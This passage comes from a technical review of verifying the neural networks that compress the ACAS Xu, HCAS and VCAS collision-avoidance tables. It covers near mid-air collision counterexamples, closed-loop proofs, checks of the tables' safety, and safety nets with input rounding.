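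Encounter B is more worrying, because the network causes the NMAC. The intruder approaches from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed, on a line the ownship has already left. For the first seven seconds the network correctly advises COC. It then turns the ownship right for 54 seconds, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass 253 feet apart. Without any advisories, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart.

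Encounter C begins 75 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The network advises a weak right turn from second 5 and a strong one for the last seven seconds. When vertical separation is lost, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit. The researchers think the ownship could have avoided the NMAC by not turning right in the final seconds. The starting state suggests a larger fault, because on straight courses the aircraft would have passed each other after 39 seconds and been about 56,000 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

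In encounter D, the network advises weak left turns, then switches to strong right at second 142. At that moment the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder has barely moved, but the network's angle input has changed from one end of its range to the other. The researchers consider this jump the likely cause of the NMAC. Inputs such as the sine and cosine of the angle would not jump.

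The search also produced some proofs. For an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it examined 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no NMAC. However, 1,000 feet per second is 592 knots, so nearly all of this range is above the 600 knots that the standards allow for. The proof also applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its measurements in the same way for the proof to cover it.

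The rounded ACAS Xu networks also passed at the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for HCAS, and the proof took 61 seconds. A proof limited to those speeds therefore leaves out the conditions in which these networks fail.

### How common such encounters are, and whose fault they are

The researchers compared their search with random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million encounters produced 17 NMACs on average. With a changing height difference, the average was 0.07, or one NMAC in about 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations, the slowest intruder in any same-height NMAC flew at 928 feet per second, so none of these NMACs resembled encounter D.

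Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into eight benchmarks for other researchers. The easier ones vary one or two quantities, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest varies the distance, the heading and both speeds. They simulated a million encounters for each, with both aircraft at the same height. In the hardest benchmark, 0.0008% ended in an NMAC when the intruder flew straight, roughly in line with the 17 in 1.5 million. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, 0.041% to 0.060% did, at least 50 times as many. The proofs and searches that assume a straight-flying intruder do not cover encounters with a turning one.

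These rates don't measure the risk in real traffic, because the simulations draw every speed and direction with equal probability. A very slow ownship therefore meets a near-supersonic intruder far more often than it would in practice. Encounter D is the only one with both aircraft below 600 knots, though the slowest intruder in the random NMACs also flew below that speed, at 550 knots.

The four encounters prove that the published networks are unsafe as controllers over the range they were trained for, but not that a certified ACAS Xu would fail in the same way. The networks reproduce an early prototype, and the tests use their raw scores without the corrections that the full system makes in flight. One of these corrections is meant to reduce changes of advice and might have altered the outcome.

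The researchers did not replay the encounters with the original table, so it is also unclear whether the compression caused the problems. If the table also turns the ownship into the intruder's path in encounter B, the network has copied the fault correctly. Otherwise, the network has failed to reproduce the table, and a check at the grid points might have revealed the error. The late start in encounter A may have little to do with the network, because a table with the same range would start just as late.

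### Following a small group of flights exactly

Forward calculations become more precise when they keep the true shape of the set of possible states instead of filling it up with boxes. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, used star sets for this. A star set consists of a centre $c$, several direction vectors $v_i$ and linear limits on how far the states may extend along them:

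$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; A\alpha \le b \,\Big\}$$

Moving, rotating or stretching a star set changes only $c$ and the vectors, and the result is exact. A ReLU unit cuts the set into at most two parts and is linear on each. When a set contains states with different advisories, the calculation splits it and follows each part under its own advisory, whereas the cell method would allow all of those advisories throughout the cell.

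Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied this to ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two in which one aircraft chases the other. They had the networks make a new decision every two seconds and verified that the ownship avoided the intruder in all ten. To save time, they skipped the early part of each encounter, when the network advises COC, and introduced uncertainty about the ownship's position only shortly before the first alert. In one chase the sets split so often that the computer ran out of memory, so they kept the uncertainty in only one direction.

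Sheikhi and Bak say the uncertainty in this work extends a few hundred feet around specific test cases. The positive results therefore don't conflict with the four near mid-air collisions, which lie elsewhere in the state space.

### Proofs without a time limit

Most forward methods cover a fixed number of seconds. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed this limit by starting from a safety proof that doesn't involve a network. Their introductory example is a car that follows another. In a simplified version, the car is safe as long as its distance $p$ is larger than the distance it needs to brake from its closing speed $v$ at deceleration $B$:

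$$p > \frac{v^2}{2B}$$

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs more than 10 metres. If every acceleration the network chooses keeps this condition true until the next decision, the car starts that decision from a safe state again, and the same argument applies. A proof about a single decision therefore covers a journey of any length.

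For VCAS, the corresponding condition comes from the earlier research on safeable advisories, and its borders are curved. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight lines so that an ordinary verifier can search for violations, then test every suspected violation against the exact curves. For the network used after "do not climb", the approximation alone produced false alarms, and the exact test was needed to prove the network safe.

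Teuber and colleagues checked eight VCAS networks with an intruder in level flight, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds to the loss of horizontal separation. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions where it gave unsafe advisories. In one example, the ownship is climbing as advised when the network's advisory changes to a descent, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows six seconds later. When the intruder also climbed or descended, even the two networks that had been safe led to NMACs.

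These six failures don't contradict the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, because it covers different networks. Those have five hidden layers of 25 units, while the ones Teuber and colleagues tested have six layers of 45 units, the same size as the networks in which Reluplex found the 3,957 unsafeable advisories.

The two positive results are also narrower than they seem. Teuber and colleagues left out COC advisories, which made up two thirds of those 3,957 counterexamples. Each network also controls the aircraft only until the advisory changes. If the network used after "do not climb" advises a climb, the computer switches to the network used after a climb advisory, which is one of the six unsafe networks.

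A complete list of a network's unsafe regions is useful for repairing it. In a version of the car example, about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues continued the training with some journeys that began in those regions, and after two rounds the network was safe except at very small distances, where an emergency brake can take over. Simulation alone can miss unsafe regions. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship through gusts, and it flew for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The simulation had missed them because the dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to appear in it.

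### Imperfect perception and newer methods

In all of these proofs, any NMAC counts as a failure, however unlikely. That is a strict standard for a system whose table allows a small collision risk in exchange for fewer alerts. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead provides guarantees about probabilities for networks based on VCAS. Such a guarantee is only as good as the assumed probabilities of pilot and intruder behaviour, but it can allow for rare manoeuvres that would make an absolute proof impossible.

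Sensor error remains a weak point of these proofs. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that don't know their exact state. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which the worst possible disturbance can force a system into danger.

Other recent methods try to make closed-loop proofs faster. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward calculations and reports large improvements over earlier tools on benchmarks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones wherever the bounds are too loose. Its test systems include a cruise control and a mechanical oscillator with four state variables, each controlled by a single network.

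Work on the ACAS Xu networks still concentrates on single decisions and the ten input-output properties. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates one of these properties. Sheikhi and Bak judged in 2023 that the available tools could not produce a full closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu covering all distances, headings and speeds. Encounters A to D already rule out such a proof for the published networks, so it would first need better networks or a narrower range of speeds.

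## Whether the table is a sound standard

Closed-loop proofs are hard to obtain, and encounters A to D rule one out for the published ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. Engineers might avoid the need for such a proof by arguing that the network inherits its safety from the table:

1. The table is safe.
2. The network gives the same advisory as the table in every state that matters.
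3. The network sits in the same surrounding system as the table did.
4. Therefore the network is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises because identical advisories in an identical system produce identical flights. If the table may be unsafe, the other two premises still support the weaker conclusion that the network is as safe as the table.

### Is the table safe?

Because the scores weigh collisions against unnecessary alerts, a table can be optimal and still give advice that leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues looked for such advice in "run 13", a development version of ACAS Xa. They worked closely with the team building it.

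They began with safe regions, the positions of the intruder from which following an advisory for the rest of the encounter can't lead to an NMAC. For a climb advisory, they took the slowest climb that still complies with it. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches the advised rate, then holds that rate. Every other compliant flight path lies above this one, so an intruder is safe if it stays below or to the side of the NMAC zone all along the slowest path:

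$$|r - r_v t| > 500\text{ ft} \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_{\min}(t) - 100\text{ ft} \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

Here $r$ is the horizontal distance, $r_v$ the closing speed, $h$ the intruder's current height above the ownship, and $h_{\min}(t)$ the minimum height the ownship can have gained relative to the intruder after $t$ seconds.

A computer can't test every $t$, so Jeannin and colleagues also described the region by its borders, which are straight lines and parabolas. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the two descriptions agree. They then proved that no NMAC can occur as long as the system only issues advisories whose safe region contains the current state, however often it changes its advice. Further proofs allow for a pilot who responds late. Clear of conflict (COC) counts as safe if some other advisory will still be safe one second later.

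These formulas make checking an advisory a matter of simple arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648.6 billion combinations of grid values in the tables. For a pilot who responds after three seconds, 97.7% of the states were "safe or unresolvable". The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion states, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory fails the test but another passes.

The 97.7% includes states in which no advisory passes, so the share of states in which the advice is safe is lower. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) counted these unresolvable states separately, but checked only the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was COC. With the same three-second delay, it found 14.95 billion counterexamples (7.6%) and 11.59 billion unresolvable states (5.9%), so the table's advisory passes in about 86%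 of the states checked. The number of counterexamples is almost the same as in 2015, so nearly all of the 2015 counterexamples seem to arise when no alert is in progress.

Many of these counterexamples are harmless, because the test assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory for good. When Jeannin and colleagues ran some of them through the full system, it often resolved the encounter with a later advisory. They therefore added a second test, which asks only whether the advisory is "safeable", meaning that a later advisory can still correct it. This table gives the number of counterexamples to each test if the pilot may accelerate at up to a third of gravity before responding:

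| Pilot's delay | Advisory not safe, but another is | Advisory not safeable, but another is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.43 billion | 353 million |
| 1 second | 15.02 billion | 139 million |
| 3 seconds | 14.95 billion | 278 million |
| 5 seconds | 15.14 billion | 545 million |

A longer delay doesn't always produce more counterexamples, because it also increases the number of states that no advisory can resolve.

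### Advice that causes a near miss

In one counterexample from 2015, the table's advice causes the NMAC. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and the aircraft approach each other at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, the ownship will pass about 1,000 feet above the intruder 22 seconds later. The table's advice is "do not climb". The ownship gains only another 155 feet before it levels off, while the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass 67 feet apart.

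In another case, the table does too little. The ownship is climbing at 10,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 800 feet above, with about seven seconds left, and the table gives "clear of conflict" (COC). If the table advises a descent one second later, a pilot who takes three seconds to respond will be too late to avoid the near mid-air collision (NMAC).

In a third example, from 2016, the table's advice fails even the safeable test. The intruder is 300 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is descending at 2,000. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent the system can advise is 2,500 feet per minute, which is slower than the intruder's, so the ownship can't escape by descending. A climb would have avoided the NMAC.

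The developers traced the "do not climb" case largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and began to improve that part of the system. They independently found a similar case in simulations and were correcting it for a later version. Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples into test encounters for the developers. A network trained on run 13 would have learned the fault too, and perfect agreement with the table's advisories would have meant that the network reproduced it.

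They discussed three ways of building the safe regions into the system. Designers could give unsafe advisories a prohibitive score before calculating the table, replace an unsafe advisory just before the pilot receives it, or lower its score during flight. Prohibitive scores could make the table harder to compress by adding sharp edges, which a network fits badly, as Julian and colleagues found with the penalty on COC. A final check that replaces unsafe advisories would work the same way with a table or a network.

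These results don't establish whether ACAS X is safe. The safe regions leave out some harmless states, so a counterexample isn't necessarily dangerous. They also assume exact sensors and aircraft that don't turn, so a state that passes may still be unsafe in real traffic. The designers accept some counterexamples so that pilots get fewer alerts. The check concerns the vertical advice of ACAS Xa, so it isn't evidence about the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu.

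The check also covers only the grid points, so Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test, not a verification. Between grid points, ACAS Xa averages the scores of the surrounding points, which can produce an advisory that none of them gives. Suppose climbing, levelling off and descending score 0, −1 and −4 at one grid point and −4, −1 and 0 at the next. Halfway between them, the averages are −2, −1 and −2, so the system advises levelling off, even though climbing scores highest at the first point and descending scores highest at the second.

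### The ten properties on the ACAS Xu tables

For ACAS Xu, the closest thing to such a check comes from Boniol and colleagues, who tested the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves. They used an exact encoding of the advisory at every grid point, with a separate table for each previous advisory. Six properties hold wherever they apply, and four fail on at least one table:

| Property | Networks checked in 2017 | Result in 2017 | Tables that fail, by previous advisory |
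|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cost of COC at most 1,500 for a distant, much slower intruder | all 45 | proved for 41 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| 2: COC not the worst advisory in the same states | 36, after a turn | violated by 35 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| 5: strong right for a very close intruder from the left | one, after COC | proved | weak right, strong right |
| 7: no strong turn if vertical separation is large | one, after COC | no answer | weak left, weak right |

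Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because Katz and colleagues checked properties 5 and 7 only for a previous advisory of COC, with τ (the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation) set to 0 seconds for property 5 and 100 seconds for property 7. The COC table satisfies both properties. They fail only after other advisories, for which nobody had claimed they hold.

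Boniol and colleagues must have kept at least part of the restriction on τ. Property 5 requires a strong right turn at close range, and property 7 forbids strong turns at any distance. The COC table couldn't pass both if the two checks covered the same values of τ.

Properties 1 and 2 have a different problem. They concern the cost of COC and its rank among the five advisories, but the encoding stores only the winning advisory. The paper doesn't explain how they were restated. Both properties cover the same states and have identical results on all five tables, which suggests that their restated versions are also the same. The most natural restatement is "the advisory is COC".

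If so, the restated property is much stricter than property 2, which only requires that COC isn't the worst choice. A table that ranked a weak turn first and COC second would satisfy property 2 but fail the restated version. Such a turn would be more cautious than dangerous, since the aircraft are more than nine nautical miles apart and need at least 44 seconds to meet. The tables still contain the costs, so anyone with access to them could test the original wording directly.

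Property 1 is the only remaining case where a proof about the networks may conflict with the tables, and that conflict depends on the unexplained restatement. The networks had already failed property 2. The tables and the networks also probably come from different versions of the logic.

The four failures are still useful findings about the tables, but none shows that following the table leads to a collision. A strong turn despite a large vertical separation is an unnecessary manoeuvre. In the states that property 5 covers, the aircraft are already within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Boniol and colleagues also proved a new property, that all five tables advise COC when an intruder no faster than the ownship is at least 8,500 feet directly behind it and heading in almost the same direction.

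### Which states matter?

If the network and the table agree in every state that aircraft can reach while following the table, the aircraft fly the same paths with either one, and disagreements in other states have no effect. But a single disagreement in one of those reachable states can take the aircraft to states they would not have reached with the table, and from then on it matters whether the network and the table agree in those new states too.

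The states that matter therefore include many that look harmless. In encounter B, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart if the network had kept advising COC, but the network turned the ownship back into the intruder's path. A comparison limited to states where a collision is imminent would have missed the decision that caused the NMAC.

An ordinary network also can't agree completely with the table, even if it matches the table at every grid point, because its smooth borders between advisories can't follow the table's stepped ones exactly. To remove this difference, the computer would have to round each measured state to the table's nearest grid point before running the network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022), who found encounters A to D, also rounded the states, but to their own grid, which doesn't make the network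 match the table.

### Does the surrounding system still work the same way?

The surrounding system uses the scores as well as the winning advisory. A network can therefore choose the same advisory as the table in every individual state and still give different advice when the system combines scores from several states. In the earlier example, the intruder is in a harmless position with weight 0.7 and in a dangerous one with weight 0.3. Here the network makes only one error, scoring the turn at −4 instead of −1 in the harmless position.

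| | COC | Weak left | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, harmless position | 0 | −1 | COC |
| Table, dangerous position | −10 | −2 | weak left |
| Table, weighted average | −3 | −1.3 | weak left |
| Network, harmless position | 0 | −4 | COC |
| Network, dangerous position | −10 | −2 | weak left |
| Network, weighted average | −3 | −3.4 | COC |

The network picks the same advisory as the table in both of these states, but it fails to advise the turn when the sensor is uncertain. The asymmetric loss does little to prevent this error, because it only lightly penalises underestimating the score of an advisory that isn't the best one.

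When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the costs for each one at run time before choosing an advisory. A replacement that gives only the winning advisories therefore can't handle these encounters, even if every advisory is exactly right. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their encoding, which reproduces every advisory in the tables.

The evidence for the table's safety has a similar gap. Jeannin and colleagues left out the corrections that ACAS Xa makes in flight to account for the ground, coordination with other equipped aircraft, and multiple intruders. Including them would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. Their result therefore applies to the table alone, while the argument from fidelity depends on the table being safe within the complete system.

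### Fidelity and safety can come apart

Each combination of the two has at least one example:

| Same advice as the table? | Safe? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The exact encoding by Boniol and colleagues advises COC when a slower intruder is far behind. On straight courses, the intruder can't catch up. |
| Yes | No | An exact copy of run 13 would repeat the "do not climb" advisory found by Jeannin and colleagues. Unless a later advisory corrects it, an NMAC follows. |
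| No | Yes | Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS networks differ from their table about 5% of the time. With a level intruder and a prompt pilot, a proof rules out NMACs. |
| No | No | The first 45 ACAS Xu networks of 2018, before the repairs, had 25% more NMACs than the table in simulation. |

"Safe" has three meanings in the table. It refers to a single advisory in the first two rows, to all encounters under stated assumptions in the third, and to a rate compared with the decision table's in the fourth. The networks that Bak and Tran tested are clearly unsafe over their full range of speeds, but nobody can place encounters A to D in the second or fourth row without flying them again with the decision table used to train the networks.

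### Which one is the specification?

Boniol and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the "ground truth" is the table or the operational requirements. One answer is that the table is the specification, and a network is correct if it does what the table does. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a Frama-C tutorial on software verification, comes close to this view when it describes ACAS Xu as a specification that the network partly implements.

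The table has advantages as a standard. It gives an unambiguous answer at every grid point, and a computer can check the network against it automatically. It also contains the designers' compromise between collisions and alerts, which a short list of requirements leaves out. Some very poor controllers would satisfy all ten properties, and the trouble with property 2 shows how easily experts can write down a requirement they don't want. If engineers only intend to change how the system stores its decisions, it is reasonable to ask them to preserve those decisions and leave any improvements to the table's designers.

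On the opposing view, the table is only a means of keeping aircraft apart. It comes from a simplified model, and downsampling and design errors can make its advice worse. Nobody wants a network to preserve the timing error in run 13, for example. A safety requirement can also remain valid when the table changes. The safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues are formulas that don't depend on any version of ACAS X, so engineers can reuse them after the developers change the scores. Bak and Tran likewise search for NMACs without consulting a table. They argue that a system should at least be safe under the ideal assumptions of their search.

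"No NMACs" can't be the whole requirement. If two aircraft are already too close, no advisory can keep them apart, so Jeannin and colleagues count a state as a counterexample only if a better advisory was available. The requirement also doesn't limit unnecessary alerts, and pilots may stop trusting a system that gives too many. Adding a limit would bring back the compromise between preventing NMACs and avoiding unnecessary alerts that the designers built into the scores.

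Engineers have resolved such conflicts case by case. Katz and colleagues blamed the network for the violation of property 8 because its advice differed from the table's. After the violations of property 2, they in effect gave up the property. When the "do not climb" advisory led to an NMAC, the developers of ACAS X set out to correct the system that had produced it. Comparing the network with the table would have revealed only the error behind the violation of property 8.

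## Making the copy exact by storing the exceptions

A network inherits the table's safety only if it gives the same advisory in every state that matters, and training alone doesn't achieve this. The large ACAS Xu network of 2016 and the HCAS and VCAS networks of 2019 give a different advisory from the table at about 2% to 5% of the grid points. Engineers can correct for this with a safety net, a small table of the cases where the network is wrong or nobody could prove it right. The onboard computer checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

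### How to build a safety net

The simplest version works with single grid points:

1. Train a network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network at every grid point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each grid point where the two differ, together with the table's advisory.
4. In flight, find the grid point nearest to the measured state and look for it in the safety net.
5. If it is there, give the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

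This invented example has six grid points that differ only in the distance to the intruder:

| Distance | Table | Network | Entry in the safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | strong left | strong left | – |
| 3,000 ft | strong left | weak left | strong left |
| 4,000 ft | weak left | weak left | – |
| 5,000 ft | weak left | COC | weak left |
| 7,000 ft | COC | COC | – |
| 9,000 ft | COC | COC | – |

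The safety net has two entries. If the intruder is 4,800 feet away, the nearest grid point is 5,000 feet, and the computer gives the stored advisory, weak left. At 6,800 feet, the nearest grid point is 7,000 feet, which has no entry, so the computer runs the network, which gives the advisory clear of conflict (COC).

Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, built a safety net of this kind for an open-source version of ACAS X. A better network makes the system smaller but no more accurate. Even a very poor network would work, but its safety net could grow as large as the whole table.

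The comparison in step 2 has to use the network exactly as it will run on the aircraft, because different software and processors round numbers differently. *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, describes a program that translates networks into code for aircraft computers. The code's results differ from the training software's by about 0.000001. A difference this small can change the advisory only where two scores are almost equal, but a table with tens of millions of grid points may contain such states.

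### What happens between the grid points

Step 5 leaves open whether the network receives the measured state or the nearest grid point. This matters because a network can match the table at two neighbouring points and differ from it in between. Suppose that the table gives COC at both 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Let $x$ be the distance beyond 8,000 feet, in thousands of feet. A network with two ReLU units could give a turn the following lead over COC:

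$$\text{lead} = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

| Distance | x | Lead of the turn | Network's advisory | Nearest entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 ft | −1 | −1 | COC | COC |
| 7,400 ft | −0.6 | −0.2 | COC | COC |
| 7,900 ft | −0.1 | 0.8 | turn | COC |
| 8,100 ft | 0.1 | 0.8 | turn | COC |
| 8,600 ft | 0.6 | −0.2 | COC | COC |
| 9,000 ft | 1 | −1 | COC | COC |

A comparison at the grid points finds no error, so the safety net stores no exceptions. But in flight, the network advises a turn whenever the intruder is between 7,500 and 8,500 feet away. With five continuous inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, the space between neighbouring grid points is a box with 32 corners. A network can match the table at all 32 corners and still give a different advisory inside the box.

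### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, close this hole by rounding the measured state to the nearest grid point before the network receives it. If $q(x)$ is the grid point nearest to state $x$, the computer runs

$$f^q(x) = f(q(x))$$

in place of the original network $f$. In the example, 8,100 feet becomes 9,000 feet, and the network gives COC. The rounded network behaves like a table that uses its nearest entry, so the computer can check it completely by running it at every grid point. If engineers also add a safety net, the system gives the advisory of the nearest table entry for every measured state.

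Whether rounding the inputs reproduces the original system depends on how the original handles states between grid points, and sources disagree about how ACAS Xu does this. Christensen and colleagues, who also round the inputs in their 2026 study, call this a deliberate deviation from the original, which they believe interpolates the scores between grid points. But the 2018 paper they cite for this, by Julian and colleagues, states that ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, and Boniol and colleagues describe the lookup in the same way. Rounding therefore preserves the behaviour of the horizontal ACAS Xu table. The confusion may come from the vertical system, ACAS Xa, which averages the scores of the surrounding points, according to Jeannin and colleagues. In a system that averages, a rounded network could match every table entry and still differ from the original between grid points.

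Jia and Rinard tested the method on an enlarged version of HCAS with four possible speeds for each aircraft. For one value of τ and one previous advisory, it has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 grid points. They trained two networks on these points and measured how long it takes to check them:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
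| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Running the network at all grid points | 0.38 seconds | 0.87 seconds |
| Checking property 9 with the verifier ReluVal | 0.62 seconds | 171 seconds |

ReluVal analyses the calculations inside the network, so its running time grows quickly with the network's size. Running the network at every point takes only slightly longer for a larger network, and the results are enough to check any number of properties. The large network would take about two minutes to run on the 120 million points of the ACAS Xu table. Running the network at every point also avoids the wrong answers that many verifiers can give because they ignore rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic.

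Engineers still have to pick the right points for each property. Jia and Rinard checked property 9 at the 60 grid points inside its region, which includes directions to the intruder from −0.4 to −0.14 radians. The grid has values at −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. An intruder at −0.395 is inside the region, but its direction rounds to −0.471, which is outside. By Jia and Rinard's definition, the check must include all 90 grid points that states in the region round to. Checking the 30 omitted points would take almost no time, and the network might violate the property at one of them.

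Rounding increased the running time by about 2%. It also makes the network's inputs less precise. The directions in the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a shift of that size places the intruder almost 800 feet to the side of its true position, which is more than the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A table that uses its nearest entry has the same error, but rounding also removes the smooth borders between advisories that Julian and colleagues credit for the networks' good results in simulation.

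Jia and Rinard suggest that a finer grid than the table's might preserve some of this benefit. Engineers could still check input-output properties at the added points, but they couldn't check whether the network agrees with the table, because the table has no entries there.

### Proving agreement over whole boxes

The alternative is to leave the inputs unrounded and prove that the network behaves well everywhere between the grid points. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, did this in the first study of safety nets for ACAS Xu. They divided the state space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. A network passes in a box $b$ if every advisory it gives anywhere in the box is one that the table gives at some corner:

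$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(b) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(b)$$

The network from the example would fail in the box from 7,000 to 9,000 feet, because it advises a turn there while the table gives COC at both corners. The safety net would then store the table's entries for this box.

The full space has 36.8 million boxes when there is no time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414 (about 260 and 245 knots), which left 304,000 boxes. They first used a fast tool, DeepPoly, to calculate bounds on the network's scores, which either proved agreement or left the question open. This took about 15 minutes per type of network. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the remaining boxes. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the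 system advises turns, because the advisories' scores are close together there.

The networks were also less accurate at short range. Damour and colleagues report that COC makes up 95% of the table's advisories at distances above 10,000 feet, but only 15% at distances below 5,000 feet, where strong turns make up 74%. An aircraft in danger is therefore more likely to depend on the safety net than one in ordinary traffic. Christensen and colleagues report overall agreement of 95.4% and 95.8% for the two best networks.

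Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by arguing that they are usually the worst case, since slower aircraft would get similar advice. This doesn't guarantee similar advice for every slower aircraft, and it doesn't cover faster ones. Encounters A to C, which end in an NMAC, each involve an aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second.

### How large the 2021 safety nets were

Storing a three-dimensional box takes 24 bytes, because each of its two corners has three numbers of four bytes each. Damour and colleagues report that storing the failed boxes takes 974 kB for the published ACAS Xu networks and about 4 kB for each of two types of network they trained themselves. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 failed boxes (13%) for the published networks and about 170 for each of the new types.

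Later accounts give larger numbers. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB for the safety nets of the best networks. ANITI, whose team includes some of the researchers from the 2021 study, lists these results for the same 304,000 boxes:

| Network | Boxes proved | Boxes left over | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ACAS Xu networks | 254,670 (84%) | 49,330 | 5 days |
| "Adversarial" | 286,023 (94%) | 17,977 | 17 hours |
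| "Corner" | 272,212 (90%) | 31,788 | 32 hours |
| "deellip" | 280,000 (92%) | 24,000 | 26 minutes |

The last three may be different networks from those of 2021, but each has far more than 170 failed boxes. The disagreement hardly affects memory use, since even 49,330 boxes take up only 1.2 MB.

The reported sizes of the networks differ much more. One type that Damour and colleagues trained has six hidden layers of 50 units, so each network has 13,305 weights. A set of 45 takes up 2.4 MB. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 MB for this type and 218 MB for another. Damour and colleagues give 150 MB for the 45 published networks, which have the same layers and should also take up 2.4 MB. The larger figures must either include something besides the weights or contain an error in the units.

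Varying the speeds makes the task much harder. ANITI reports proofs for 93% of the 36.8 million boxes with two of its networks, after 3 days for one and 29 days for the other. It estimates that the published networks would take more than a year. Storing the corners of a five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes, so the roughly 2.5 million unproved boxes need about 100 MB for their corners alone. This is close to the entire 120 MB target and covers only one value of τ.

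### Matching the corners is not the same as matching the table

Damour and colleagues write that the combined system will give exactly the same outputs as the table. This is true in the 87% of boxes where the table gives the same advisory at every corner. In the other 13%, the condition allows the network to give any of the corners' advisories. Suppose the table gives a turn at 7,000 feet and COC at 9,000 feet. If the table uses the nearest entry, its advisory changes at 8,000 feet, but a network whose advisory changes at 7,300 feet also meets the condition. For an intruder 7,600 feet away, the table would give a turn and the network would give COC.

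The condition can even miss an error at a grid point. Suppose the table gives COC at 5,000 feet, a weak turn at 7,000 feet and COC at 9,000 feet. A network that always gives COC passes in both boxes, because COC is allowed in each, but it never gives the turn. This can happen only where a different advisory appears in every box that touches the grid point, so it is probably rare. Checking the grid points as well would catch the error.

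The three methods therefore give different guarantees once the safety net is in place:

| Method | At the grid points | Between the grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the grid points, inputs not rounded | the table's advisory | no guarantee |
| Check at the grid points, inputs rounded | the table's advisory | the advisory of the nearest entry |
| Proof over boxes | the table's advisory, with rare exceptions | the advisory of one of the surrounding entries |

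Rounding gives the strongest guarantee of agreement and requires the least computing. A proof over boxes is useful if engineers want to keep the network's smooth borders and still rule out advice that none of the surrounding entries supports.

### The 2026 study of HCAS and VCAS

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), rounded the inputs and looked for the networks that make the whole system smallest. They trained 40 networks for HCAS and nine for VCAS, and varied four features of their design:

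- two, three, five or seven hidden layers
- 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 units per layer
- ReLU or one of two alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU, which don't turn every negative number into zero
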